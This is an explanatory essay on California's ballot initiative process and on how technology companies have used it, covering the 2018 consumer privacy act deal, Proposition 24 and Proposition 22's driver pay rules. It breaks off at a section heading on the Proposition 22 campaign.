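# What Tech Industry Ballot Campaigns Reveal About Future AI Ballot Measures

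## How a proposal gets onto a state ballot

A ballot initiative is a proposed law or change to a state constitution that citizens put forward by petition and voters accept or reject at an election. The sponsors write the text and collect signatures from registered voters. If they collect enough, the proposal goes on the ballot even if the legislature and the governor oppose it. California adopted the process at a special election in October 1911, the tenth state to do so, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017). Governor Hiram Johnson had promised citizens a way to make law without his office or the legislature.

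Companies can use the process as easily as citizens can, and technology companies now do. In 2020 Californians voted on Proposition 22, which concerned the employment status of ride-hailing drivers. In late 2025 OpenAI proposed an initiative on companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed for ongoing, human-like social conversation. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, called this a new arena for AI policy. California's rules matter most in that arena because most of the industry's largest companies are based in the state.

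### Kinds of measure

Ballotpedia's *Indirect initiative* counts twenty-six states that give citizens some version of this power. Twenty-one allow the initiative statute, an ordinary law that voters pass directly. Eighteen allow the initiative constitutional amendment, which ranks above ordinary law and which no legislature can change without voter approval. Mississippi is one of the eighteen, but its process can't be used because its constitution requires signatures from five congressional districts and the state has had only four since 2001. Florida and Illinois allow amendments but not statutes, so a sponsor there has to write policy into the constitution. Amendments usually require more signatures than statutes, though Nevada requires fewer.

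In nine states, sponsors of a statute can, or must, use an indirect initiative, which goes to the legislature first. Massachusetts is the most important example for technology companies. Its legislators have a set period to adopt the proposal as written. If they reject it or do nothing, it can go to the voters, and the legislature may put its own alternative beside it on the ballot. Some states require sponsors to collect more signatures after the legislative stage. In Ohio, sponsors need 124,046 signatures to bring a proposal before the legislature and the same number again to reach the voters.

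The veto referendum, which 23 states allow, lets opponents of a law that the legislature has just passed petition for a public vote on whether to keep it. In California, they have 90 days from enactment and need as many signatures as for an initiative statute. They cannot challenge certain laws, including urgency statutes, tax levies and ordinary state spending, according to the California Secretary of State. The referendum attracts companies because it suspends a law early. Under section 9033 of the California Elections Code, the law stops having effect as soon as opponents file enough signatures, before anyone checks whether they are valid. It stays suspended until the vote unless the petition fails or its sponsors withdraw it. Since these votes take place only at general elections, every second November, a company can delay a law by well over a year even if it loses the vote.

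### California's steps, in order

An initiative starts with a filing at the attorney general's office. Whoever submits the text becomes its proponent and has the legal power to withdraw it later. The state charges a $2,000 fee and refunds it if the measure qualifies within two years. The text may cover only one subject.

The attorney general then posts the text online for 30 days of public comment. During that time and for five days afterwards, the proponent can amend it, provided the change is germane to the original purpose. After that the wording is fixed, and a proponent who finds a mistake has to file a new initiative. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, an analysis from a firm that tracks state legislation, raised the concern that an AI measure worded in 2025 would become law only in 2027, and nobody could adjust it in between.

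While the comment period runs, the state's Department of Finance and the Legislative Analyst (the legislature's budget office) estimate what the measure would cost. They have 50 days from the filing. The attorney general then has 15 more days to write a title and a summary of at most 100 words, which appear on every page that voters sign. No one may collect signatures until the summary is written.

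Sponsors have 180 days from the summary date to collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor for a statute, or 8 percent for a constitutional amendment. For 2026, those thresholds are 546,651 and 874,641 signatures, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide*. A statute campaign that uses the full period must collect an average of about 3,000 valid signatures a day.

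The number of signatures California requires depends on turnout in the most recent election for governor. A proposed statute needed 365,880 signatures in 2017, after a low-turnout race. Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California* records 12.5 million votes in 2018, which raised the requirement to about 623,000. The November 2026 vote for governor resets it for later filings.

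Most people who collect signatures for large campaigns are paid, and states have limited room to regulate them. Colorado required circulators to be registered Colorado voters and to wear identification badges, and it required sponsors to report each circulator's name, address and pay. In 1999 the US Supreme Court struck down all three rules as burdens on political speech, according to the University of Vermont's *Initiatives and Referendums* (2024). California instead requires a notice on the petition telling voters that the circulator may be a paid worker or a volunteer and that they have the right to ask.

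Once a proponent has collected a quarter of the required signatures (136,663 for a statute), they must notify the state, and the legislature must hold hearings. The legislature cannot change the measure or keep it off the ballot. Legislators learn from the hearings that a sponsor is serious, and a sponsor who would rather have a bill than a campaign gets a chance to talk to them.

County officials then check the signatures. They have eight working days to count them all, then 30 working days to compare a random sample with the voter rolls. The sample must include at least 500 signatures or 3 percent of those filed in the county, whichever is larger. If the sample projects a valid total below 95 percent of the requirement, the measure fails. If it projects more than 110 percent, the measure qualifies without further checking. For a 2026 statute, that meant at least 601,317 projected valid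 signatures, according to Lassen News' *Secretary of State announces new measure eligible for November 2026 General Election* (2026). A projection between 95 and 110 percent triggers a check of every signature, with another 30 working days allowed. Campaigns therefore pay for many more signatures than the law requires, to make up for invalid ones and to avoid the delay of a full check.

A measure that passes the check is "eligible". It becomes "qualified" only on the 131st day before the general election, when the secretary of state, who runs California's elections, certifies the list. In 2026 that day was June 25, and the California Secretary of State (2026) certified 14 measures, nine of them initiatives and five from the legislature. For the November 2028 election, it will be June 29.

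To qualify by late June, a campaign that might need the full signature check has to submit its signatures in March, and one that wants all 180 days to collect them has to file its text around July of the year before. Missing the June deadline can delay a measure by two years. One initiative, on home loans for University of California staff, received its summary in November 2025 and had a quarter of its signatures by January. Officials finished the full check on October 2, 2026, and the measure is now on the Secretary of State's list for November 2028.

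### Withdrawal

Until 2014, a California proponent could not withdraw an initiative after handing in the petition, even if the legislature had since passed something the proponent preferred. The California Legislature's *Initiative measures* (2014), usually known as SB 1253, moved the withdrawal deadline to the day of certification. It also created a 30-day comment period and extended the time for collecting signatures from 150 days to 180.

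A proponent who already has the signatures can therefore legally offer to withdraw the petition in exchange for legislation. But a proponent who seeks or accepts money or anything else of value for withdrawing it faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to three years in custody, or both.

Under the original version, every proponent had to sign the withdrawal, so one holdout could block it. In 2022 legislators negotiated a law on plastic packaging with the three proponents of an initiative on plastic waste. According to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *SB 297 (Allen)* (2023), one proponent at first held back the required letter, so for a time voters might have faced an initiative that the new law had already replaced. Timing was also a problem, because a proponent who withdrew early had to trust the legislature to pass the bill, and legislators who passed the bill early had to trust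 the proponent to withdraw.

SB 297, which became law in October 2023, dealt with both problems. A majority of the proponents can now withdraw an initiative after the petition is filed, and they can make the withdrawal conditional on a named bill. Under section 9604 of the California Elections Code, the withdrawal notice identifies the latest published version of the bill, and the withdrawal takes effect if that bill becomes law before certification. If legislators amend the bill after the notice is filed, the notice lapses, and the initiative stays on course for the ballot unless the proponents file a new notice.

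Sponsors withdraw initiatives this way often enough to change what reaches voters. Ballotpedia (2026) counts 19 initiatives withdrawn since the 2014 law, five of them in 2026. Nine others stayed on the 2026 ballot, so more than a third of the initiatives that got that far that year never went to a vote.

### Passing, conflicting, changing

Statutes and amendments both pass with a simple majority of the votes cast on the measure. A measure takes effect five days after the secretary of state files the official result, unless its text names a later date.

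Two measures on the same subject can both pass. Under the California Constitution, where their provisions conflict, those of the measure with more yes votes prevail. In 1990 the California Supreme Court ruled out most cases in which, on a literal reading, the nonconflicting provisions of the measure with fewer yes votes would survive. If the two measures present themselves as alternatives, or if each sets up a comprehensive scheme for the same subject, only the one with more yes votes takes effect, and courts may not enforce parts of the other unless the measures themselves show a different intent. Klaus and colleagues' statement that the chatbot measure with the higher majority would become law is therefore right for full-scale rivals, but not for every pair of measures that overlap. Drafters often specify in the text what happens if both measures pass. Opponents of a proposed tax on billionaires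 put two measures on the November 2026 ballot with clauses under which the one with more votes would override the tax entirely.

States differ widely in how easily legislatures can change an initiative statute after voters approve it. In eleven of the 21 states with initiative statutes, the legislature can amend or repeal one immediately, according to Ballotpedia's *Legislative alteration*. Eight others impose a waiting period, a supermajority or both. Only Arizona and California require a new public vote for substantive changes, and California lifts that requirement when the initiative itself lets the legislature act. Most California initiatives that do so require a two-thirds vote of both houses and a change consistent with the measure's purpose, according to Micheli's *Vote requirements for the Legislature to amend voter-approved ballot measures*. MultiState says lawmakers could amend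 the chatbot statute once it took effect, but doesn't mention that their power to do so without a public vote would depend on the statute's amendment clause.

### Why nobody can cap the spending

Federal law limits how much a donor may give to a candidate for Congress, but two Supreme Court decisions bar states from setting similar limits on donations to ballot measure campaigns.

The first, *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), concerned a Massachusetts law that made it a crime for banks and business corporations to spend money on ballot questions that did not materially affect their business. Several companies wanted to campaign against a graduated income tax. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment protects speech on public questions even when the speaker is a corporation. Limits on campaign money are usually justified on the grounds that politicians may do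 favors for their donors, but a vote on a law involves no candidate who could do so.

Three years later, *Citizens Against Rent Control v. Berkeley* extended the reasoning from a company's own spending to its contributions. The Court voted eight to one to strike down Berkeley's $250 cap on donations to ballot measure committees. Justice Byron White dissented in both cases. In *Bellotti* he argued that the state gives corporations legal advantages so that they can build wealth, and may stop them from using that wealth to gain an unfair political advantage. His objection was to unequal influence rather than bribery, and the majority did not accept it as a reason to restrict speech.

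States are left with disclosure requirements. California's SB 1253, for instance, requires the state to publish the ten largest contributors for and against each measure. *Initiative and Referendum in the 21st Century*, an old report by the National Conference of State Legislatures, acknowledged that the courts had made petition circulators and campaign finance hard to regulate.

### How often initiatives become law

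Klaus and colleagues count 2,152 California initiatives submitted since the process began. Of these, 401 reached the ballot and 35 percent of those passed, so about 140, or between 6 and 7 percent of all filings, became law. The California Secretary of State's *Initiative Totals by Summary Year*, which ends just before the November 2024 election, lists 138 approvals out of 2,148 filings.

The share of titled initiatives that gather enough signatures has fallen sharply. Of the 207 titled before 1950, 123 gathered enough, or 59 percent. Of the 968 titled from 2000 to 2019, 106 did, or 11 percent, and 40 became law, or about 4 percent. The low filing fee probably explains part of the drop. Anyone can get a title for $2,000, and many who do have no money to circulate a petition.

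The 6 percent rate mostly reflects initiatives whose sponsors were not companies or well-funded advocacy groups. For those sponsors, the more relevant figure is the pass rate once on the ballot, which was 38 percent for measures titled from 2000 to 2019. Klaus and colleagues note that undecided voters tend to default to "no", so even a sponsor who can pay for the signatures starts the campaign at a disadvantage. Neither rate counts an initiative as a success if its sponsor withdraws it in exchange for a bill. The state's tally lists 141 withdrawals separately from the 1,605 failures but doesn't show how many of them led to a law.

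## Trading an initiative for a law: California's 2018 privacy act

On June 28, 2018, San Francisco property developer Alastair Mactaggart withdrew a consumer privacy initiative that already had enough signatures for the November ballot. He withdrew it because the legislature had passed a bill on the same subject that day and Governor Jerry Brown had signed it. The bill became the California Consumer Privacy Act, the first broad consumer privacy law in any US state.

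### The initiative

Mactaggart had no background in privacy. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Picking Up the Mop* (2018), which retells a New York Times profile of him, traces his interest to a friend at Google who told him that people would "flip out" if they knew what the company held on them. He looked for federal or state rules on how companies could use the data and concluded that there were none. This was a slight overstatement, since California already required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and businesses to tell customers, on request, what customer data they had shared. But outside banking, customers had no general right to stop the sharing.

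He filed an initiative with Mary Stone Ross, a former CIA analyst and lawyer for the House Intelligence Committee. According to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*, they submitted one text in September 2017 and a second in October, and circulated only the second. It covered businesses that had at least $50 million in annual revenue, made half or more of their revenue from selling personal information, or sold the information of 100,000 or more people or devices a year. Consumers could ask such a business what kinds of information it collected about them and who received it, and could tell it to stop selling the information. The business could not treat them worse for asking.

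Consumers, whistleblowers and public agencies could all enforce these rules. Someone whose data leaked could sue without proving injury, and consumers could sue over other violations too. This right of individuals to sue, called a private right of action, drew the sharpest attack. The opposing campaign, the Committee to Protect California Jobs, argued that only trial lawyers would really benefit. It also objected to rules that would apply only in California.

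The California Chamber of Commerce sponsored that committee. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave it $200,000, as did two car industry groups, and Amazon and Microsoft gave $195,000 each. The committee raised $2.15 million in all and had spent only $1.28 million when the fight ended. Mactaggart supplied $3 million of the supporters' $3.05 million. The supporters outspent the committee by more than two to one, but only because the companies had not yet started the expensive part of the campaign.

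Facebook left the committee early. In March 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app. Mactaggart's campaign delivered a letter asking the company to stop fighting the initiative, and on April 11 Facebook announced that it would give no more money. Mactaggart congratulated it on having "dropped its opposition." CalMatters' *Facebook to stop spending money against California privacy measure* (2018) also reported the opposition campaign's account that Facebook still opposed the initiative and had only stopped paying to defeat it.

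The signature drive ran from December 18, 2017 to early May. The campaign needed 365,880 valid signatures and turned in about 625,000, a surplus of 71 percent. It needed the surplus because it filed late, on May 3, nine days after the date the state recommends for petitions that need only a sample check. The result came on June 25, three days before the deadline. If the sample had come out closer to the requirement, officials would have had to check every signature and could not have finished in time for the 2018 ballot.

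### A week in June

The companies now faced an expensive campaign that they might lose, and legislators offered an alternative. Assemblymember Ed Chau and Senator Robert Hertzberg negotiated a compromise with Mactaggart and put it into AB 375, a bill of Chau's on internet providers that had stalled the year before. Emails obtained by the news site The Intercept show industry lobbyists working on the text at the same time. The site's *Google and Facebook Are Quietly Fighting California's Privacy Rights Initiative, Emails Reveal* (2018) describes a lobbyist for TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google and Facebook, updating a coalition of businesses on efforts to weaken the bill.

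By June 22 lawmakers were "scrambling" to meet the deadline (Associated Press, 2018). Since 2016 the state constitution has required legislators to publish a bill's final text at least 72 hours before the last vote, so they had until Monday, June 25 to settle the wording. Mactaggart said he would take his initiative to the November election if the bill failed. He was "content either way," according to Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline*.

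Both houses passed AB 375 unanimously on Thursday, June 28, a few hours before the deadline, and Brown signed it. The California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018) announced the withdrawal the same day.

To protect themselves, the legislators ended the bill with a clause saying it would take effect only if the proponents withdrew initiative number 17-0039. Mactaggart, in turn, waited for the governor's signature before withdrawing the initiative. Neither side had to trust the other for long, but the arrangement worked only because everything happened within hours. The 2023 law on conditional withdrawals gave proponents a less nerve-racking way to do the same thing.

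### What changed between the initiative and the statute

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018) gave consumers some rights that the initiative lacked and covered more businesses. It was weaker than the initiative mainly in enforcement.

| | Initiative | AB 375 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | $50 million in revenue, or half of revenue from selling data, or data on 100,000 people or devices sold | $25 million in revenue, or half of revenue from selling data, or data on 50,000 people, households or devices |
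| Right to know | Categories of information and who received them | The same, plus the specific pieces of information |
| Right to delete | None | Yes, with nine exceptions |
| Right to stop sales | Yes | Yes, and no sale of data on under-16s without permission |
| Price for people who opt out | Must be the same | May differ if the difference reflects the value of the data |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Data breaches, without proof of injury, and other violations | Certain data breaches only |
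| Other enforcement | Public agencies and whistleblowers | Attorney general only, after 30 days to fix the violation |
| Later changes | Voters must approve, unless the text lets the legislature act | Legislature can amend by ordinary bill |

The initiative would have let people sue a company that ignored their request to stop selling their data. Under AB 375, only the attorney general could sue over an ignored request, with a civil penalty of up to $7,500 for each intentional violation.

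The law kept a narrower private right of action, which applied when a business failed to take reasonable security measures and someone stole or exposed unencrypted personal information. The consumer could recover statutory damages of $100 to $750 per incident, or actual losses if they were higher. Before suing for statutory damages, the consumer had to give the business 30 days' notice, and the business could avoid paying them by fixing the violation in that time. Consumers also had to notify the attorney general, who could forbid the suit.

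A breach affecting a million Californians could still cost a company between $100 million and $750 million in a class action. But a company can reduce that risk by securing its data, whereas the initiative would have allowed private suits over the whole business of selling data.

### Why both sides settle

Mactaggart told the Sacramento Bee that the bill was less far-reaching than his initiative but more than good enough. CalWatchdog (2018) reported that he preferred "certainty" to a costly fight with the technology companies. A small model shows why a deal like this can suit both sides.

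Let *p* be the chance that the measure wins, *V* its value to the proponent and *C* the cost of the rest of the campaign. Going to the ballot is worth *pV* − *C* on average, so the proponent should accept any bill worth at least that much. Money already spent on signatures is left out because it is gone either way. The opponents lose *L* if the measure passes and spend *D* trying to stop it, so the ballot costs them *pL* + *D* on average, and they should accept any bill that costs them less.

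Suppose, using invented numbers, that the measure has a 60 percent chance of passing, and that passage would be worth $100 million to its proponent and cost the companies $100 million. The proponent still has to spend $10 million on the campaign, and the companies would spend $30 million. The proponent would then accept a bill worth at least $50 million (60 − 10), and the companies would accept one that costs them up to $90 million (60 + 30). Both sides would prefer any bill between those figures to a ballot campaign. The $40 million gap equals what they would save by not campaigning.

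Companies rarely bargain seriously until a sponsor has the signatures, because their expected cost is much lower before then. If they assume that a sponsor who has only filed a text has an 11 percent chance of qualifying, the rate for recent California initiatives, their expected cost is about $10 million. Once the signatures are in, it is the full $90 million. Most of what Mactaggart got for his $3 million was this increase in the companies' expected cost.

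The bargain is most likely to fail when the sides disagree about the odds. If the proponent believes the measure has an 80 percent chance of passing and the companies believe it has a 30 percent chance, the proponent wants at least $70 million and the companies will give up no more than $60 million. In general, if the measure is worth as much to one side as it costs the other, a deal is possible only when the disagreement about *p*, multiplied by the stakes, is less than the combined campaign costs. With $100 million at stake and $40 million in campaign costs, the proponent can be up to 40 percentage points more optimistic than the companies. With $1 billion at stake and the same campaign costs, the limit is 4 points. Measures with higher stakes should therefore be harder to settle, unless both sides read the polls the same way.

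The failed talks over California's billionaire tax in 2026 fit that pattern. A health workers' union proposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of about 200 billionaires, which it said would raise roughly $100 billion. CalMatters reported in June that the union had offered to accept 2 percent and that Governor Gavin Newsom had rejected the offer at once. Campaign costs are tiny next to such a sum, so avoiding the vote would have saved little. The model also leaves out the role of officials. The billionaires would have paid the tax, but Newsom and the legislature controlled the bill, and a deal needs officials who are willing to pass it, as they were in 2018.

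The proponent also has to believe that the bill will last. If the proponent sees a 30 percent chance that the legislature will gut the example's $70 million bill the next year, the bill is worth only $49 million to them, and the ballot is the better choice. The same possibility makes the bill more attractive to the companies. If the two sides agree about the risk, they can allow for it by making the bill stronger at the start. But if the proponent rates the lobbyists' chances of gutting the bill higher than the lobbyists do, the proponent will go to the voters.

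The formula oversimplifies what people want. A proponent who dislikes risk will accept less than *pV* − *C*, which is how Mactaggart described his own choice. The two sides may also value parts of a measure differently. Mactaggart publicly summarized his goals as making companies disclose what they knew, stop selling it on request and keep it safe. That summary did not include lawsuits, which were a central complaint of the opposing campaign. The private right of action was therefore the obvious concession, because removing it saved the companies a great deal and probably mattered much less to Mactaggart.

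### Whether the threat alone moves legislatures

Game theorists have extended this reasoning. If everyone knows what voters want, a legislature facing a credible threat of an initiative should pass a compromise before the measure reaches the ballot. The availability of the initiative process would then change laws even in states where citizens rarely use it.

In *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives*, Elisabeth Gerber (1996) built a model of this kind and tested it on laws requiring parental consent for teenagers' abortions. She compared each state's law with the view of its median voter, the person in the middle of the range of opinion. Legislatures in initiative states passed laws closer to that view than legislatures in other states did, even after she controlled for other differences between the states.

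The paper covered a single, unusually emotive issue, and its opinion data were thin. Wikisum's *Gerber*, a set of old notes on the paper by graduate students, lists samples of 55 to 107 people per state. Other political scientists who looked at a broader range of policies in the 1990s found no evidence that initiatives made states more responsive to public opinion.

The economist John Matsusaka (2012), in *Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process*, tried to separate the effect of the threat of an initiative from the effect of actual votes. He compared each state's policy with majority opinion on nine issues with two possible outcomes, including the death penalty, same-sex marriage and term limits. In states without the initiative process, policy matched majority opinion 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The figure was 56 percent in initiative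 states that had not approved an initiative on the issue, and 78 percent in those that had.

After controlling for the size of the majority, income, education and region, Matsusaka estimated the effect of the threat alone at 9 percentage points. Approving an initiative added another 26, for a total of 35. The threat therefore appears to have an effect, but a smaller one than the theory suggests. The difference between the two estimates was not quite statistically significant, and the larger one depends heavily on term limits. When that issue was excluded, the estimated effect of approval grew but was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

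This is limited evidence for a sponsor hoping for a deal. The 9 points are an average over all issues where an initiative state had not approved a measure, and in most of those cases nobody had filed one. A sponsor with 600,000 signatures and a deadline three days away is making a much more specific threat. AB 375 would appear in data like Matsusaka's as an effect of the threat, mixed in with cases where nobody had made one. Also, none of the nine issues involved regulating an industry that could pay for a large campaign.

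He also found that in states where voters had rejected a conservative initiative, policy was 21 points more likely to be liberal than in states without the process. He thinks legislators learned from the vote and moved the opposite way. Only about 5 percent of his observations involved a failed measure, so the estimate is shaky. If it holds, a loss sets back the sponsor's cause as well as wasting the campaign money. In the example above, if a defeat set the cause back by $20 million, the least the proponent should accept would fall from $50 million to $42 million.

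Randolph (2010), in *Measuring the Indirect Effect*, counted bills instead. Legislatures enacted more of them in states where initiatives were easier to qualify and where lawmakers had less power to alter the results. That is consistent with legislatures acting to head off initiatives, but the count includes every bill passed, even trivial ones, and does not measure whether voters liked them.

Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016), who studied Swiss cantons, describe the evidence on whether direct democracy brings policy closer to public opinion as mixed. They explain that the effect depends on how far politicians' preferences are from voters', since there is no gap to close when the two already agree. If they are right, the threat of an initiative will have the most effect when a popular rule is stuck in the legislature, as privacy rules seem to have been in 2018.

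Many sponsors use ballot measures mainly to influence the legislature. Matsusaka cites a survey by Gerber in which businesses and other groups ranked signaling support to legislators as their most important reason for putting a measure on the ballot, ahead of passing it.

### Lawmaking under duress

Critics of AB 375 complain that one rich man forced the legislature to write a complicated law in about a week. If legislators had refused, they would have faced a ballot measure that was much harder to amend. The public had a few days to read a compromise that the lobbyists and Mactaggart's side had been working on. When the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill two days before the final vote, senators acknowledged that it would need changes after it became law.

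The text supports the complaint. The version Brown signed refers to sections 1798.106 and 1798.109 of the Civil Code, which the bill does not contain. The references are probably left over from an earlier draft. The bill also misnames the main federal health privacy law as the Health Insurance Portability and Availability Act, instead of "Accountability Act."

The complaint also has a theoretical version. Legislators who don't know what voters think may give in to a group with extreme views because they overestimate its chances, moving the law away from what most people want. Matsusaka discusses this result from his earlier work with Nolan McCarty.

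The usual reply is that legislators can improve a bill, whereas voters can only accept or reject it. Here legislators added the right to delete and the protection for under-16s, and they could correct the law's drafting errors within months. If voters had approved the initiative, its mistakes might have stayed in force until another election, depending on its amendment clause. Lawmakers also had more than four months to prepare. The campaign reported in February that it had a quarter of the signatures it needed, the point at which California requires legislative hearings.

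The reply is convincing on the quality of the law but weaker on the process, because legislators had no time to examine most of what they could in principle have improved. The rush also suited the companies, because the bill would have to be reopened. That gave the companies another chance to change it in the legislature, where they had more influence than at the ballot box.

### After the deal

Legislators published the first amendments that summer. *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicted that a very long list of changes would follow and called this the trade-off that Mactaggart and his allies had knowingly accepted in June. The first round, which Brown signed in September 2018, helped consumers by taking away the attorney general's power to block their lawsuits, but it also made explicit that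 those suits could concern only data breaches and delayed enforcement until as late as July 2020.

In 2019 business groups supported a series of bills to narrow the act before it took effect. Some passed, including a temporary exemption for much of the data that employers hold on their workers, but the most ambitious stalled. A bill to strengthen the act by letting consumers sue over any violation, backed by Attorney General Xavier Becerra, also stalled. The act survived the year mostly intact, though its supporters had to defend it bill by bill.

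Mactaggart returned to the voters with a second initiative, which became Proposition 24 on the November 2020 ballot. Its drafters cited the 2019 bills as a reason for it. The official summary, reproduced in Californians for Consumer Privacy's *Campaign to Begin Gathering Signatures for Ballot Measure*, describes a right to correct inaccurate information and a right to limit the use of "sensitive" information such as precise location, health, race and private communications. The measure also barred businesses from keeping personal data for longer than reasonably necessary.

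Mactaggart's second initiative, Proposition 24, did not restore what he had given up in 2018. It still limited lawsuits by individuals to data breaches, with a small extension to stolen passwords, and it raised one of the thresholds for coverage from 50,000 consumers to 100,000. That may be why the big technology companies stayed out of the campaign. Mactaggart again paid for most of the campaign, which cost several million dollars, and the opposing committee raised only a small fraction as much. The best-known opponents were privacy advocates. The ACLU of California objected that companies could still charge people more for privacy, and Mary Stone Ross, who had filed the 2018 initiative with Mactaggart, campaigned against Proposition 24. It passed with about 56 percent of the vote.

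The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposition 24*, the text of the measure as published by the new regulator, recounts that more than 629,000 people signed the 2018 petition and that the legislature acted in response. Its amendment clause addressed the weakness of the 2018 deal by allowing the legislature to make only changes that are consistent with the act's purpose and further it. Those changes need a simple majority, a lower bar than the two-thirds that most California initiatives set. Lawmakers can therefore strengthen privacy protections easily. If they weaken them, the change can be challenged in court as unlawful, but someone has to sue and win to overturn it.

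Proposition 24 also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, with a five-member board and guaranteed funding of $10 million a year. The 2020 measure directed the agency to write detailed rules for automated decisions, including rules on consumers' rights to opt out and to learn how such systems reach their decisions.

The agency took nearly five years to write the rules. Early drafts covered software that merely helped people make decisions, some targeted advertising, and the use of personal data to train AI systems. Businesses objected to the cost, and in April 2025 Newsom wrote to the agency urging it to narrow the rules. The board removed the advertising and training provisions and limited the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. The amendment clause didn't prevent these changes, because it restricts the legislature, not the agency's choices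 about its own regulations.

The board adopted the final version in July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved it that September. Its requirements on automated decisions apply when a business uses such technology for significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or give them a loan, a home or medical care. The business has to tell people beforehand and explain on request how the system reached its result. It must also let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as when it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses already using these systems have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the requirements on automated decisions.

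## A law written by the companies it governs: Proposition 22

In 2019, a year after Mactaggart used a petition to make technology companies accept a law, Uber, Lyft and DoorDash tried the same tactic to win an exemption from a California bill on their drivers' employment status. While the bill was still before the legislature, they set aside money for an initiative and said they would rather have a deal. The legislature passed the bill without the exemption, so the companies took their own text to the voters in November 2020 as Proposition 22.

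### What the companies wanted to avoid

Uber and Lyft treat their drivers as independent contractors running their own businesses, not as employees. Unlike contractors, employees in California are entitled to at least the minimum wage for every hour worked, overtime, rest breaks and paid sick leave, and their employers pay for unemployment insurance and workers' compensation.

In April 2018 the California Supreme Court made it much harder for businesses to classify workers as contractors. The case, *Dynamex*, concerned a courier company that had reclassified its employed drivers as contractors. Under the court's "ABC" test, a worker is an employee unless the hiring business proves that the worker (A) is free from its control, (B) does work outside its usual business and (C) has an independent trade of the same kind. Part B is the hardest for a company that sells rides to prove. Uber argued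 that its business is technology and that driving falls outside it.

*Dynamex* applied the test only to the state's wage orders, which set rules on pay, hours and breaks. Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5) extended it to the rest of the Labor Code and to unemployment insurance. On August 30, 2019, with the bill close to a final vote, Uber, Lyft and DoorDash each put $30 million into campaign accounts, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 22, App-Based Drivers as Contractors and Labor Policies Initiative (2020)*. The money made their threat of a ballot measure believable before anyone had collected a signature. The legislature passed the bill anyway, by 61 to 16 in the Assembly and 29 to 11 in the Senate, and Newsom signed it on September 18. The companies filed their initiative on October 29.

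The companies didn't change their drivers' status in the meantime. Uber and Postmates, a delivery company, asked a federal judge to suspend AB 5, and she refused in February 2020. That spring Attorney General Becerra and several city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft for misclassifying drivers, and on August 10 a San Francisco court ruled for the state. Uber and Lyft lost their appeal on October 22, twelve days before the election. KQED (2020), the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that they would have 30 days to start treating drivers as employees unless Proposition 22 passed, so in effect the voters were deciding the lawsuit.

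### The pay floor, worked through

Proposition 22 classifies a driver as a contractor as long as the company meets four conditions. The company can't set the driver's hours, require the driver to accept any particular request, stop the driver from working for a competitor except in the middle of a job, or stop the driver from taking other lawful work. In exchange, the companies must give drivers a package of benefits that the companies designed.

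Proposition 22's main guarantee to drivers is 120 percent of the state or local minimum wage, whichever is higher, plus 30 cents a mile for vehicle costs. It covers only "engaged time", which runs from the moment a driver accepts a request until the ride or delivery ends. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2020) told voters that the minimum did not apply to time spent waiting.

Let *m* be the minimum wage and *u* the share of logged-in time that is engaged. The guarantee per hour logged in is then 1.2 × *u* × *m*. A driver who is engaged 60 percent of the time is guaranteed 72 percent of the minimum wage for each hour logged in. The guarantee exceeds the minimum wage only if the driver is engaged more than 83 percent of the time (1 ÷ 1.2).

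Vehicle costs lower it further, because the mileage payment also stops when the passenger gets out. In an invented but plausible example, using the $14 minimum wage that applied to large California employers in 2021, a driver covers 20 miles in a logged-in hour, 14 of them while engaged. The wage part of the guarantee is $10.08 and the mileage part is $4.20. If the car costs 50 cents a mile to run, the driver spends $10 and keeps $4.28. At 30 cents a mile, the driver keeps $8.28.

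The companies compare pay with the floor over a period of up to 14 days, so high pay on one day can offset low pay on another. Tips don't count toward the floor, which helps drivers. Drivers keep anything they earn above the floor, so the floor is a poor guide to typical pay.

The two sides' forecasts in 2020 differed partly for that reason. Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich, labor researchers at UC Berkeley, had estimated that the measure guaranteed the equivalent of $5.64 an hour in an employee's pay. The companies' campaign, Protect App-Based Drivers and Services, publicized a much higher forecast in a release titled *Prop 22 would lead to hourly earnings well above California's minimum wage*. In that forecast, Christopher Thornberg of UC Riverside and a co-author expected drivers to average $25.61 to $27.58 an hour after accounting for expenses and waiting time. *The Effects of Proposition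 22 on Driver Earnings* (Jacobs and Reich, 2020) responded to a report by Thornberg that Lyft had funded. A guaranteed minimum and an expected average can both be right and still be $20 apart, but voters comparing the two numbers were unlikely to realize this.

The health stipend also counts only engaged time. Drivers who average 25 engaged hours a week for one company get a payment worth 82 percent of the average premium for a basic plan on the state's insurance exchange. Those with 15 to 25 hours get half as much. A driver engaged 60 percent of the time would need to be logged in almost 42 hours a week to reach 25, and hours for different companies can't be combined.

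The companies also have to insure drivers against accidents on the job. Cities and counties lost the power to pass new rules on drivers' pay, scheduling and benefits. Protect App-Based Drivers and Services (2021) published the measure's text with its own notes, and a clause near the end shows that the drafters cared most about contractor status. If a court strikes down any part of the section on that status, the rest of the chapter becomes invalid too, including the pay floor and the stipends.

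### The campaign

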